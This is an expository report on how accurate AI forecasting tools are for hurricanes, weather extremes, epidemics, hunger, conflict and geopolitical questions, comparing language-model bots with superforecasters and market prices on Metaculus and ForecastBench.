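Emergency managers worry most about rapid intensification, a rise in wind speed of at least 30 knots in 24 hours, because a moderate storm can become severe when it is too late to evacuate. The Atlantic had 23 such episodes in 2025. Over the 2023 to 2025 seasons, official forecasts predicted more of these episodes than the models available in real time did. Local 10 reports that DeepMind's ensemble gave the best probabilities of rapid intensification two to three days ahead in 2025, but did poorly at shorter lead times. It may therefore help most with early decisions about moving supplies and staff.

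Decision makers need consistency as well as accuracy. As Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's forecasts had the smallest errors overall but swung back and forth, while the official track moved steadily east. James Franklin, the former Center forecaster who compiled the figures, thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner. The Center knowingly gives up some accuracy for consistency, because people would soon stop listening to a county that ordered and cancelled an evacuation with every model run (Local 10).

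### Weather beyond the training data

An AI weather model learns from a few decades of weather, and the storm that matters most may be stronger than any in that period. Researchers call an event a "gray swan" if it is physically possible but absent from the record. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) simulated this situation in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* They used an AI model called FourCastNet and deleted every training sample in which air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals, which removed roughly all storms of Category 3 and above. They then trained the model on the rest and tested it on the 20 Category 5 storms of 2018 to 2023, whose pressure fell below 970 hectopascals.

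The model missed all of them. Pressure in its predicted storms barely fell below 980 hectopascals, and when a forecast began with a storm stronger than any in its training data, it predicted that the storm would weaken. Versions trained on the full data did fairly well, as did versions trained with the same number of samples removed at random, so having less data did not cause the failure. Most troubling for testers, the model that failed matched the others on everyday weather and storm tracks, so an ordinary benchmark would have passed it. Its forecasts also gave no sign that they were wrong.

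Sun and colleagues also removed strong storms from the training data one ocean basin at a time. The model could still forecast Category 5 storms in that basin with some success, apparently because it had learned from similar storms elsewhere. For 3 of 13 storms in the western Pacific, it did about as well as the model trained on the full data. A hurricane unlike any in Florida's history may therefore pose no special problem if the training data include a similar storm off the Philippines. Including deep winter storms from higher latitudes did not help, because they draw their energy from a different process, even though their pressure can be equally low. The experiment left a much larger gap in the training data than operational tools have, since their data include Category 5 storms. It does not show how a tool would handle a storm stronger than any in its training data.

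Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, looked for the same weakness in real weather. They collected every case in 2020 in which heat, cold or wind at a point on the map broke its record for that month since 1979, including 162,751 heat records. Three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, were mostly more accurate than the European centre's high-resolution physics model on ordinary days, but the physics model was more accurate on the records at nearly every lead time. The AI models predicted too few records, and the further the weather exceeded the old record, the more they underestimated how extreme it would be.

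The replies make two objections, both based on what a single-number forecast means. Suppose a town's record is 41°C, and tomorrow is equally likely to bring 38°C or 42°C. Developers trained these AI models to minimize squared error, and forecasting the average, 40°C, does that best. Such a model will never forecast a record here, even though the chance of one is 50%. A physics model computes one possible course of the weather, so half the time it will forecast 42°C. If a tester then looks only at days when records were broken, the physics model gets credit for the records it forecast correctly and no penalty for its false alarms. Zhang and colleagues had anticipated this second objection and repeated the test on days when a model *forecast* a record. The result was the same, but the objection about averages still stands.

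*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) used the same method to convert each model's single-number forecast into a probability distribution before scoring it. After this conversion, the AI models, especially GraphCast and FuXi, gave more information about extremes than the physics model in most settings, including at record levels. A user who read the original number as tomorrow's temperature would have missed this information.

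AI ensembles can be tested more directly because they produce probabilities themselves. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) scored two of them on the heat records of 2022. Depending on lead time, 39% to 45% of the records were hotter than every run of the European centre's physics-based ensemble predicted, compared with 9% to 17% for DeepMind's WeatherNext 2. For London on 19 July 2022, for example, every physics-based run was too cool three and a half days ahead. At three days, WeatherNext 2 also had a 24% better Brier score for records than the physics-based ensemble. Weather services usually correct physics-based forecasts statistically before issuing them. This correction alone cut the physics-based ensemble's share of missed records to between 9% and 16%, but it closed only part of the gap in Brier score.

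Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) also found in *Beyond the record* that AI ensembles forecast heat better than the physics-based ensemble, by 18% to 34% at two days and 2% to 10% at ten. The results for wind were less clear. Three of the four AI models beat the physics-based ensemble for winds at the level of the old record, but two of those lost their lead on the most extreme winds at longer lead times. The fourth, a small version of GenCast, was worse than the physics-based ensemble throughout.

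Even the good results on heat need careful reading. About 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement at two days came from raising fewer false alarms when no record fell. This helps a city that can open its cooling centres only a few times a year, but it is much less useful to a hospital whose main concern is an unannounced heatwave. The results also depend on which dataset is treated as the "true" weather, because both of the usual ones are partly produced by models. When Van Velthoven and colleagues switched from one to the other, three of the four AI models generally lost their lead at the record threshold for heat. Wessel and colleagues' result held up when they checked it against weather stations.

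AI tools can forecast heat beyond the range of the record, but they still have some difficulty doing the same for the peak winds of cyclones. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found that FGN, a DeepMind ensemble, gave better probabilities for a storm's position than the European physics ensemble in about 90% of 41 storms in 2025. But the winds on its map were too weak at short and medium lead times, and its ensembles did not represent the uncertainty well. A county that uses the forecast track to plan evacuations and the forecast wind speed to plan building closures should have evidence that both are accurate.

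### Epidemics

A country has one flu season a year, and fifty states that share it are not fifty independent cases. Google Flu Trends, the best-known failure in the field, began in 2008 as an attempt to track flu faster than official data did. *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data* (2009) describes how Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues compared 50 million common search terms with past records of doctor visits for flu-like illness and kept the 45 that fitted best. Google could then estimate the current level of flu a week or two before the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reported it.

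*The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) found that Google's flu estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011, and early in 2013 they were more than double the official figure. A projection from CDC figures that were already weeks old was more accurate, with an average error of 0.31 percentage points against 0.49 for Google's tool. Combining the two reduced the error to 0.23. Google had compared many search terms with only a few flu seasons, so some terms matched by chance or because they were popular in winter. Google also kept changing its search engine, which changed what people typed. It stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

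During the pandemic, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected forecasts from dozens of teams every week before the outcomes were known. The teams used methods ranging from epidemic equations to machine learning, so the Hub's record covers epidemic forecasting as a whole, not AI alone. In *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality in the United States* (2022), Cramer, Ray and colleagues found that about two-thirds of the models beat a simple baseline on deaths, and that the Hub's combined forecast was the most consistently accurate. Deaths are easier to predict than cases because they follow cases by several weeks, so forecasters can anticipate many of them.

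COVID-19 cases were harder to forecast. Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of COVID-19 case forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, scored about 9.7 million forecasts from 24 teams. Most models beat the baseline overall. But as cases climbed in the winter wave of 2020, and again with the Delta and Omicron variants, ranges that should have contained the outcome 95% of the time contained it less than half the time. Health ministers most need forecasts when the trend is about to change, which is when the stated ranges were least reliable. A model that extends last month's trend will do well during a long rise or lull but miss the turn, and there are only a few turns a year to learn from.

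Flu forecasts after the pandemic had similar trouble. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (Mathis, Webber and colleagues, 2024) reports that only 6 of 23 models beat the baseline on hospital admissions in 2021–22, when flu behaved unusually, and 12 of 18 did in 2022–23. Because a tool's performance can change that much between winters, one good season is weak evidence that it will do well in the next.

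Results since 2025 are better, though they come from backtests, which are tests on events whose outcomes are already known. In *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025), Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues at Google had a language model write and improve forecasting programs. Fourteen of these programs outperformed the CDC's combined forecast of COVID-19 hospital admissions. In *Advancing real-time infectious disease forecasting using large language models* (2025), Du, Zhao and colleagues gave a language model case counts and written descriptions of policies and new variants, and had it predict whether admissions would rise or fall. It did better than existing models on past data from US states. Such descriptions might help when a trend is changing but case counts do not yet show it. A health ministry should still ask for a season of forecasts made in advance,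 because a developer who can try many programs on an old season will find some that fit it by luck.

### Hunger and displacement

Food-crisis models predict an outcome that is partly a judgment, because committees of analysts decide how hungry a district is. Most committees use a five-phase scale called the IPC, on which phase 3 is a crisis and phase 5 is a famine. They generally place a district in phase 3 when at least 20% of its people are in that condition or worse. Lentz, Baylis and colleagues, in *Official estimates of global food insecurity undercount acute hunger* (2025), found unusually many assessments just below the 20% line and estimated that the official figures miss about one in five people in urgent need.

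A model trained on these classifications learns the committees' caution along with the causes of hunger. It can score well by predicting the committees' decisions, even when those decisions are wrong. An aid director who wants to know who will go hungry should also ask for a test against household surveys.

The usual baseline for hunger forecasts again assumes that the present situation will continue, since a district in crisis this season will probably be in crisis next season. In *Predicting food crises using news streams* (2023), Balashankar, Subramanian and Fraiberger searched 11.2 million news articles for mentions of causes such as drought, conflict and rising prices. Across 21 countries from 2009 to 2020, models that used the news made substantially better district forecasts, up to 12 months ahead, than similar models without it. Reporters can cover a price shock or a blocked road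 before the next official assessment, but they may miss districts they can't reach, which are often where hunger is worst.

Shorter-range forecasts can use more recent data. In *Forecasting trends in food security with real time data* (2024), Herteux, Räth and colleagues used the World Food Programme's daily monitoring to forecast food consumption over 60 days in parts of Mali, Nigeria, Syria and Yemen. The main difficulty was that the records were short. The method that performed best was less prone to overfitting, or mistaking chance patterns in a small dataset for real ones. The study covered too few countries to show that the method would work in others.

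The data can also disappear. FEWS NET, the American famine warning network, went offline for months after the United States froze its foreign aid in January 2025. A model that uses FEWS NET's classifications would have had to run on old ones, and nobody could have checked its forecasts against new ones. This rarely happens to storm forecasters. Hunger forecasters are most likely to lose data during a war or a political crisis, which is also when food supplies fail.

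Forecasts of displacement have similar problems. On 1 April 2026 the International Organization for Migration forecast that 304,362 people in Somalia would have to flee fighting, drought or floods within three months, according to The Economist's *Cloudy, with a chance of revolt* (2026). Less than three weeks later, one of its data scientists said that the forecast might well be only a few per cent off. It was too early to judge a three-month forecast, and the figure was more precise than any such model can be. The organization published the number in advance, so anyone can check it. It deliberately blurred the locations because a precise map could draw unwelcome attention to already vulnerable people.

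### War and unrest

The best predictor of conflict is past conflict, as Katayoun Kishi, chief data scientist at the conflict-monitoring group ACLED, told The Economist. This makes a forecast of "no change" a hard baseline to beat, but also a misleading one. Suppose 10 of 100 districts have fighting this month. Next month it stops in one of them and breaks out in one of the 90 that were peaceful. A forecast of no change is right about 98 districts but misses the only new conflict. A model could also be 98% accurate and be just as useless for prevention because it misses the same outbreak.

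Outbreaks of conflict are comparatively easy to predict in countries with a recent history of violence, but in peaceful countries they are rare and hard to predict. *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention* (Mueller and Rauh, 2022) is about these harder cases, and it shows that the topics of newspaper articles give some warning of them. Buyers therefore need a separate score for places without recent fighting, because an average over all places mostly measures how well a model predicts that wars will continue.

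The first VIEWS prediction competition tried to deal with this by asking for the change in deaths rather than the number. Entrants had to forecast African conflicts from October 2020 to March 2021 before those months began. In *United they stand* (2022), Vesco, Hegre and colleagues report that a combination of the entries did better than the average entry. That is useful to an agency with several models, but it does not show that the combination could warn of a new war. The later competition, which asked for probability distributions, included a tougher baseline that draws its forecasts from the deaths each country had over the past year.

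On the Kenya-Somalia map in *The geometry of conflict*, at least 12 of the 19 squares where VIEWS predicted more than seven deaths were false alarms. The developers of a rival model chose the region, so the figure is not an estimate of VIEWS's overall record. But it shows how much a map can overstate the number of dangerous places, even where fighting is already under way.

ACLED's own model, CAST, predicts the number of violent events up to six months ahead. According to The Economist, it correctly predicted two battles, four attacks on civilians and no bombings in the Brazilian state of Ceará in July 2023. Gangs had already been fighting there, however, and the result would mean little if June's counts were similar. ACLED also covers many regions each month, so some predictions will be exactly right by chance. A fair test would compare CAST's average error across all regions with the error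 from repeating each region's latest count, and would make the same comparison for months when violence rose or fell sharply.

*Applying AI to Strategic Warning*, a joint report published in April 2025 by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) in Washington and CETaS, the security centre of Britain's Alan Turing Institute, found that no existing system could reliably predict geopolitical flashpoints. Both groups have close ties to the security services. A year later, Corrado Scognamillo, of the UN Development Programme's crisis-risk unit, told The Economist that his team considers only three public models useful, among them CAST and VIEWS, and only once strife has begun. All the models seemed to him unreliable at predicting new conflicts. He thinks the data often miss what sets off a crisis. Inequality, for example, may rise for years without trouble until people come to see it differently,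 and no statistical office measures that change in perception.

More computing power will not provide this information, and some of it may not exist at the time of the forecast. For example, a ruler may not have decided yet whether to attack. Rulers can also plant false evidence once they have decided, and disinformation already makes social media a less reliable guide to unrest. Some conflict forecasters now pay for human sources or seek undercover access to the group chats of violent organizations.

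RAND, an American think tank, finished a system called Integrated Strategic Forecasting in February 2026. In May, at The Economist's request, the system estimated a 20% chance that Iran's regime would collapse or be replaced by the end of the year. Anthony Vassalo, who runs the project, calls it "the better crystal ball". The forecast used no classified intelligence, and no analyst checked its inputs or outputs, though analysts normally do this for government clients. According to Fortune (2026), the system also draws on the pooled opinions of people who are not experts on the subject, so its forecasts do not measure what AI can do alone.

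Many experts would have given a lower probability than RAND's 20%. The Islamic Republic has survived every year since 1979, which suggests a base rate of about 2% a year, though few of those years included open conflict with the United States. If the regime lasts until the end of December, RAND's forecast will get a Brier score of 0.04 and an expert's forecast of 5% will get 0.0025, where lower is better. If it falls, the scores will be 0.64 and 0.90. Neither outcome would show whether RAND's system is well calibrated, because judging that takes many published forecasts. RAND gave this one to a newspaper before the outcome was known, which at least starts a public record.

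### Two reported successes

The strongest claims for AI in war come from predictions that outsiders learned of afterwards. Rhombus Power, a Silicon Valley company that sells to American defence and intelligence agencies, predicted Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine with 80% certainty four months ahead, according to the Associated Press's *US intelligence agencies' embrace of generative AI is at once wary and urgent* (2024). Many experts still doubted weeks before the invasion that it would happen, so if the report is right, this was a good forecast.

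But the public cannot check it. Rhombus did not publish the forecast beforehand, nor has it published a list of its other forecasts. If it gave an 80% chance to five invasions in those years and only this one took place, its record would be terrible, with an average Brier score of 0.52, even though its claim about Ukraine would still be true. Four months before the invasion, in late October 2021, newspapers were already reporting Russian troop movements, and within days the director of the CIA flew to Moscow to warn against an attack. The forecast should therefore be compared with what American intelligence already believed, and a tool that drew on the same satellite images may have added little.

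More evidence is available on Raven Sentry, which American intelligence officers built to warn of insurgent attacks in Afghanistan. Thomas Spahr, of the US Army War College, describes it in *Raven Sentry* (2024). The system searched unclassified data, such as weather, news, social media and commercial satellite images, for patterns that had preceded earlier attacks. By October 2020 it was 70% accurate. According to The Economist's *How America built an AI tool to predict Taliban attacks* (2024), this meant that when the system gave an attack its highest probability, 80% to 90%, an attack followed 70% of the time.

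On that definition, three in ten of its most serious alarms were false, and the system was somewhat overconfident. A commander could accept this if the response was only to put guards on alert. The figure leaves out attacks that came without a warning and has no baseline for comparison. In a district where insurgents attacked in seven weeks out of ten, an officer who predicted an attack every week would have been right just as often. Spahr compares the system with human analysts and finds that its advantage is mainly speed.

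Some of the false alarms may have been successes, because insurgents may call off an attack when they find the target well guarded. Nobody can tell these from plain errors without knowing the insurgents' plans. The forecasts were internal, and the system's use ended with the American withdrawal in August 2021, so there was no long record to settle the question. Spahr expects future opponents to adapt, as Iraqi insurgents did when they learned to burn tyres in the streets to block the view from American aircraft. An enemy who knows what data a warning system uses can try to corrupt that data.

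## How accurate language models are on political and economic events

Language models have a longer public record than the war-warning systems of Rhombus or RAND, because forecasting tournaments have scored them against people since 2024. Typical questions are how many vehicles Tesla will deliver in a quarter, or whether OpenAI will file for a stock market listing by a certain date. By summer 2026, the best systems were about as accurate on such questions as the best human forecasters. There is much less evidence on the harder questions a minister would ask in a crisis.

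### From a question to a probability

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs simple bots that share instructions and differ mainly in their language model. Each bot receives the question, some background, the rules for judging the outcome, the date and a summary of recent news. It then has to write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, one scenario that ends in "no", one that ends in "yes", and finally a probability. Metaculus also tells the bots that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo, since the world usually changes slowly. This is good advice for most questions, but it could make a bot slow to react in the week a war starts.

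The leading systems do more at every step. The company Cassi's system first splits the question into smaller ones and writes search queries for each, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026). For a question about whether a government will fall by June, the smaller ones might be how many seats its coalition holds and when the next confidence vote is due. The system discards irrelevant or outdated articles. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reads their reasoning and sets the final probability. GreeneiBot2, which won Metaculus's spring 2026 bot tournament, runs several searches in parallel and takes screenshots of the web pages that will determine the answer. Metaculus's *FutureEval* (2026) adds that winning bots often adjust their probabilities afterwards and cap the most extreme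 ones.

Combining forecasts helps only as far as their errors differ. Suppose that each forecast's error has variance *σ*² and that any two errors have correlation *ρ*. The average of *n* forecasts then has an error variance of

*σ*² × [*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*]

Averaging ten forecasts cuts the variance of the error by 63% if their errors have a correlation of 0.3, but by only 18% if the correlation is 0.8. Ten runs of one model on the same articles will share most of their mistakes, so their close agreement is poor evidence that they are right. Adding weak forecasters can also make a team less accurate. In spring 2026, the best bot scored −4.51 against a team of professionals, where zero would be a tie. Teams of two to ten bots scored around −2, but a team of all 173 bots did clearly worse.

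How well a forecasting bot searches for information matters at least as much as which model it uses. After surveying bot makers in spring 2026, Metaculus concluded that they should work on research features before reasoning features. The survey covered 48 competing bots and found correlations, which don't establish that better searching caused the better scores. But that spring's tournament was also the first in which none of Metaculus's own simple bots reached the top ten. The best of them used GPT-5.1 and scored higher than the one with the newer GPT-5.2, although their margins of error overlapped. A vendor who advertises a forecaster "built on the latest model" therefore tells buyers little about its accuracy. Buyers need a score for the whole system, and a new score whenever any part of it changes.

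### The shrinking gap to professionals

In most seasons, Metaculus also gives some of the bots' questions to ten hand-picked professional forecasters and hides their answers from the bots. It picks the ten best bots by their results on the *other* questions, so a bot cannot enter the team through luck on the questions being compared. For a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is

100 × ln(*p*<sub>bots</sub> / *p*<sub>pros</sub>)

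where each *p* is the probability that a team gave to what actually happened. Suppose the professionals gave an event 60% and it happened. A score of −20 means the bots gave it about 49%, and a score of −1.25 means they gave it about 59%. The table shows the average scores that Metaculus reported up to spring 2026.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
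| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the bots came closer still in summer 2026, with a score of −0.26. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time.

The bots showed no clear progress through the first four seasons, then nearly caught up with the professionals by the next comparison. The Q2 2025 result rests on 93 questions and the spring 2026 result on 99, so each average is uncertain, but the two intervals do not overlap, which makes the improvement very unlikely to be luck. The evidence that the bots now match the professionals is weaker, because the spring interval still allows for a professional lead of almost five points. A real gap could fail to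 reach statistical significance because there were too few questions to detect it.

In spring the professionals did better than the bots on 64% of the questions, but the bots tended to win by larger margins. The bots did best on questions that asked for a number and worst on multiple-choice questions, of which there were only nine.

An agency that buys one bot will get somewhat less accurate forecasts than the team's. Nine of the ten professionals beat every individual bot in the spring, and four of the ten still did in the summer. To match the team, the agency would have to run several good systems and combine their forecasts.

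People and bots compete individually in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest. In September 2026, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reported that an AI had won it for the first time. On 20 August, a bot called laertes was leading the summer Cup and AI systems held five of the top ten places, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville works with Preseen, a forecasting company whose system came third in the spring Cup. A year earlier, de Neufville had written that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions.

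Alexander (2026) points out in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that a Cup has only about fifty questions and luck plays a large part. One win is therefore weak evidence of a system's skill, though five places in the top ten are harder to explain by luck.

Rankings also depend on who else takes part. One of Metaculus's simple bots came 33rd among 1,130 people in the spring 2026 Cup, which puts it in the top 3%. Among the forecasters who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions, it came 33rd of 54. A vendor could truthfully advertise the first figure, but the second is more relevant to a buyer such as an agency, whose analysts forecast regularly instead of stopping after a few questions.

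### Parity with superforecasters

The other main public test is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. It compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. Half of its questions come from data series such as share prices, interest rates and counts of armed clashes. The other half come from prediction platforms, where people bet or vote on events. These "market questions" more often require judgment about a one-off event.

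In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI systems had probably reached parity with superforecasters. Cassi's system led, followed by entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. If a system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a difference like the observed one would arise from 14% of the time for Google DeepMind's entry to 41% for Cassi's, so the differences were not statistically significant. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, which no named system had done before.

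Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by superforecasters, replied within days. It has an interest in the answer, but its arguments can be checked. *Not So Fast* (2026) first objects that the human scores date from July 2024, when the superforecasters answered once and largely alone. They normally work in teams and update their forecasts as news comes in. ForecastBench has to estimate how they would have done on questions they never saw, and the Institute itself says this estimate becomes less reliable over time.

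This is a fair criticism of ForecastBench, but it does not apply to the Metaculus tournaments, which recruit professionals to answer the same questions as the bots in the same season and combine the professionals' forecasts. In July, Good Judgment cited those tournaments to support its position, because Metaculus had described the professionals as leading "by a large margin". The spring results, published on 2 September in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026), showed that the gap had almost disappeared there too.

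The Institute promised a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. On 19 November, Alexander (2026) still cited the July finding in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. An agency should look for the new round's results before it relies on the claim that models match superforecasters who last answered in 2024. It should also check whether the superforecasters could work together and revise their answers, since otherwise the new round would address only half of the objection.

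### What the market price contributes

Good Judgment's second objection, which is more serious for anyone who wants to use these tools in a crisis, is that a model could score well on ForecastBench's market questions by repeating the market price. Each forecaster sees this price, which is the probability on the betting or voting platform ten days before forecasts were due. Forecasts from GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its instructions.

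Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, tested this objection on 423,396 market forecasts. The analysis uses the fact that ForecastBench already measures a question's difficulty by the error of the market price. If *p* is the forecast, *m* the price and *o* the outcome (1 or 0), the adjusted score is

(*p* − *o*)² − (*m* − *o*)²

averaged over the questions. Anyone who submits exactly *m* every time scores zero, and a negative score means that the forecaster improved on the price. The superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.0830 on questions where the price had 0.1003, so their adjusted score is −0.0173. Cassi's best entry has −0.0220.

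Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price. No entry did significantly better once Dominus allowed for the number of tests, since a few of that many entries will look good by chance. Cassi's entry and the superforecasters beat the price when tested alone, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Dominus considers it fair to test them alone because others had singled them out before the analysis began.

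Dominus describes the 442 as having lost to the price they were shown, but the *m* in the score is the price on the day forecasts were due, which is ten days later and somewhat more accurate. A comparison with the price that forecasters actually saw gives a similar result. Of 273 entries on the public leaderboard, 204 scored no better than they would have by copying that price.

ForecastBench also ran its own models, which have no search tools, on the same questions with and without the market price. On its index, a perfect forecast scores 100 and a constant forecast of 50% scores 50. The typical score was 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, while copying the price would have scored about 71. The models were therefore barely more accurate than a constant forecast of 50% when they lacked the price, and typically less accurate than the price when they had it.

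The leading systems do more than copy the market price, since they also search for their own evidence. The superforecasters saw the same prices, and one wrote that "the current market price of 36% is about right". But nobody has published a test of the leading systems with and without the price, so their accuracy without it is unknown. A buyer can ask the vendor to run this test with betting sites blocked from the system's searches, because the system could otherwise find the price itself. That could also happen in the Metaculus tournaments.

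The Financial Times compared an AI system with the market and with superforecasters on US interest rate decisions. According to Good Judgment, the AI matched the market, and its written reasoning showed that it had relied heavily on market prices. Before the September 2025 decision, the superforecasters put the probability of a rate cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI was at one point below 90%. The Federal Reserve did cut rates, and Good Judgment presents this as evidence of the superforecasters' superior judgment. But on one decision, the difference between 100% and 92% changes the Brier score by only 0.0064, and a forecaster who keeps saying 100% will eventually be wrong and score badly. Good Judgment also claims that superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on such decisions, which would be more convincing if it were accompanied by the full record.

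Some AI companies say they have beaten the market with real money. One founder told Alexander, who believes the claim, that an AI had turned $35 into $2 million on the betting site Kalshi in seven months. Profit would be good evidence that an AI had information that the market price did not reflect, but founders whose systems lost money are unlikely to mention it at a conference.

ForecastBench scores also change for reasons unrelated to skill. The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts had not changed since 2024. The index depends on the average difficulty of all questions, and the newer ones were harder. A system that scored 78 in August may therefore be better than one that scored 79 in April.

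### When there is no price to start from

About half of ForecastBench's market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, so bettors considered them almost settled. In a crisis, the important questions are unsettled and often only hours old, and governments dispute the facts. These questions may have no market, or one where only a few people bet small sums.

In *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026) offer some reason for optimism about the thin markets. They asked four older open models, without search tools, to forecast 4,974 questions that already had a forecast from a market, a crowd or a statistical model. They did not show the models the existing forecasts. The best model's Brier score was about 25% worse than that of the existing forecasts, so replacing those forecasts with the model's would have been a mistake.

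Mixing the two worked better. If *g* is the existing forecast and *f* the model's, the combined forecast is

*g* + *λ*(*f* − *g*)

where *λ* is the weight on the model. If analysts say 70%, the model says 45% and the weight is 0.2, the answer is 65%. Past results determine the best weight:

*λ* = −E[(*f* − *g*)(*g* − *o*)] / E[(*f* − *g*)²]

The numerator measures whether the model's forecast tends to be lower than the existing forecast when the existing one is too high, and higher when it is too low. A model can do this often enough to be useful even if it is less accurate overall than the existing forecast. Combining the model's forecasts with the existing ones, using weights fitted to each source, improved on the existing forecasts by 3.35% (95% interval 1.80% to 4.90%). A later test on 1,173 newer questions found a similar gain, but the estimate was too uncertain to confirm the result.

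The models contributed most on questions with few participants. Their average weight was 0.20 in the quarter of questions with the fewest participants and 0.03 in the quarter with the most. On Polymarket, a large betting site, they added almost nothing. An aid agency with three analysts covering a country that few forecasters follow may therefore gain more from a model than a finance ministry that can consult a busy prediction market. However, the study did not test the hardest case, a question with no earlier forecast to correct.

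Tiwari and colleagues also found that showing a model the existing forecast first cut the value it could add by about half. An agency should therefore get the model's probability before telling it what the analysts think. This takes no extra effort and leaves separate records of the two forecasts, which the agency can use to learn how much weight to give each.

### Models in an unfolding war

In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) tested language models on the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, which began in late February 2026, after the models' training data ended. They chose 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March and, at each one, gave the models only news published before it. The pool of articles grew from 158 to 1,787, and the researchers left out the oldest ones whenever the text exceeded a length limit. They removed articles with duplicate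 titles but kept overlapping and contradictory reports from different outlets, as an analyst would find them. The models then answered 42 questions with probabilities, such as whether Iran would try to disrupt shipping through the Strait of Hormuz.

The models reasoned well about military build-ups, energy supplies and other material constraints. Before the first strikes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 argued that the American deployment was so large that withdrawing it without major concessions would destroy Washington's credibility. The models were less reliable on politics with many actors, where they had to interpret signals or judge how secure a leader was. At first they also expected the war to be contained quickly, but as it went on they predicted a longer conflict and became more pessimistic.

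The models' answers could depend on how the question was worded. On 27 February all the models treated American strikes as imminent when asked about strikes. When asked separately whether Washington might prioritize sanctions or diplomacy, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash gave that a fairly high probability because mediators had reported progress in talks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed closer to its first answer. A briefing officer who had asked GPT-5.4 or Gemini only the second question would have given the minister a calmer forecast. Users can check for this inconsistency in a minute, before the outcome is known, by asking for both the chance of strikes and the chance of no strikes. If the two add up to 130%, at least one of them is wrong.

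The study cannot show how accurate models are in wartime. Li and colleagues say they did not intend it as a benchmark, and it did not compare the models with human forecasters. They counted anything that had not happened by the time of writing as a "no", although the war was still going on. They also chose the 11 moments after the events, partly by asking people in the region what they remembered most vividly. A question such as whether Gulf states could become direct targets is much easier to think of afterwards. Analysts in a real crisis have to work out the right questions before any model can answer them, and tournaments do not test that skill either.

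In an answer that the study quotes under 28 February, a model discusses the appointment of Mojtaba Khamenei as Iran's supreme leader, which the study's timeline places on 3 March. Either the study misplaced the quotation or the model had access to later news, a kind of leakage that tests on past events have to rule out.

### Questions that nobody has tested properly

After talking to people at the Forecasting Research Institute, Alexander accepts that AI now equals or beats top human forecasters on ordinary questions. It is still unclear how quickly its accuracy falls as questions become less ordinary, and several of Alexander's examples of less ordinary questions are the kind that decision makers ask most.

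AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as what will happen if a border closes, than on plain ones in tests the Institute ran about a year before Alexander spoke to experts, apparently because the systems could not fully handle the concept. The experts expected gradual improvement and thought that AI was still behind the best superforecasters. They were preparing a new test, with results due in a few months. Several companies already sell conditional forecasts, although no one has yet shown that they work.

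Causal questions are harder still because of confounders, such as a bad economy that helps the opposition win and then continues after it takes office. Alexander describes a possible workaround in which an AI forecasts the outcome for every combination of factors that might matter, then compares cases that differ only in the election result. Ten yes-or-no factors give 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a panel of people but manageable for software. At least one company tries something similar, but no study has measured how well it works. The method also fails if the list omits a factor that matters, and a model can make the same mistake in all 1,024 forecasts.

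The Institute is checking causal forecasts with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and play on. Lee and colleagues used the same method in their strategy-game tests, where the models usually revised their forecasts in the right direction but by the wrong amount. The real world is harder to forecast than a game, but Alexander hopes the drop in accuracy from plain to causal questions may be similar in both, which is plausible but untested.

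A third example is progress in AI. In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it did so within months. A single miss could be bad luck, but forecasters have underestimated AI progress year after year, which suggests a systematic bias. Wars and bank runs also break with recent trends when they start, and a tournament with a few hundred mostly ordinary questions will include very few such events.

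Before a crisis, an agency can fill part of this gap itself by writing fifty questions of the kind its decision makers ask, leaving out any that a betting site covers, and recording forecasts from the tool and from the agency's analysts separately. Results on even a small set like this would be more relevant to its work than another public leaderboard ranking.

### Models that play the leaders

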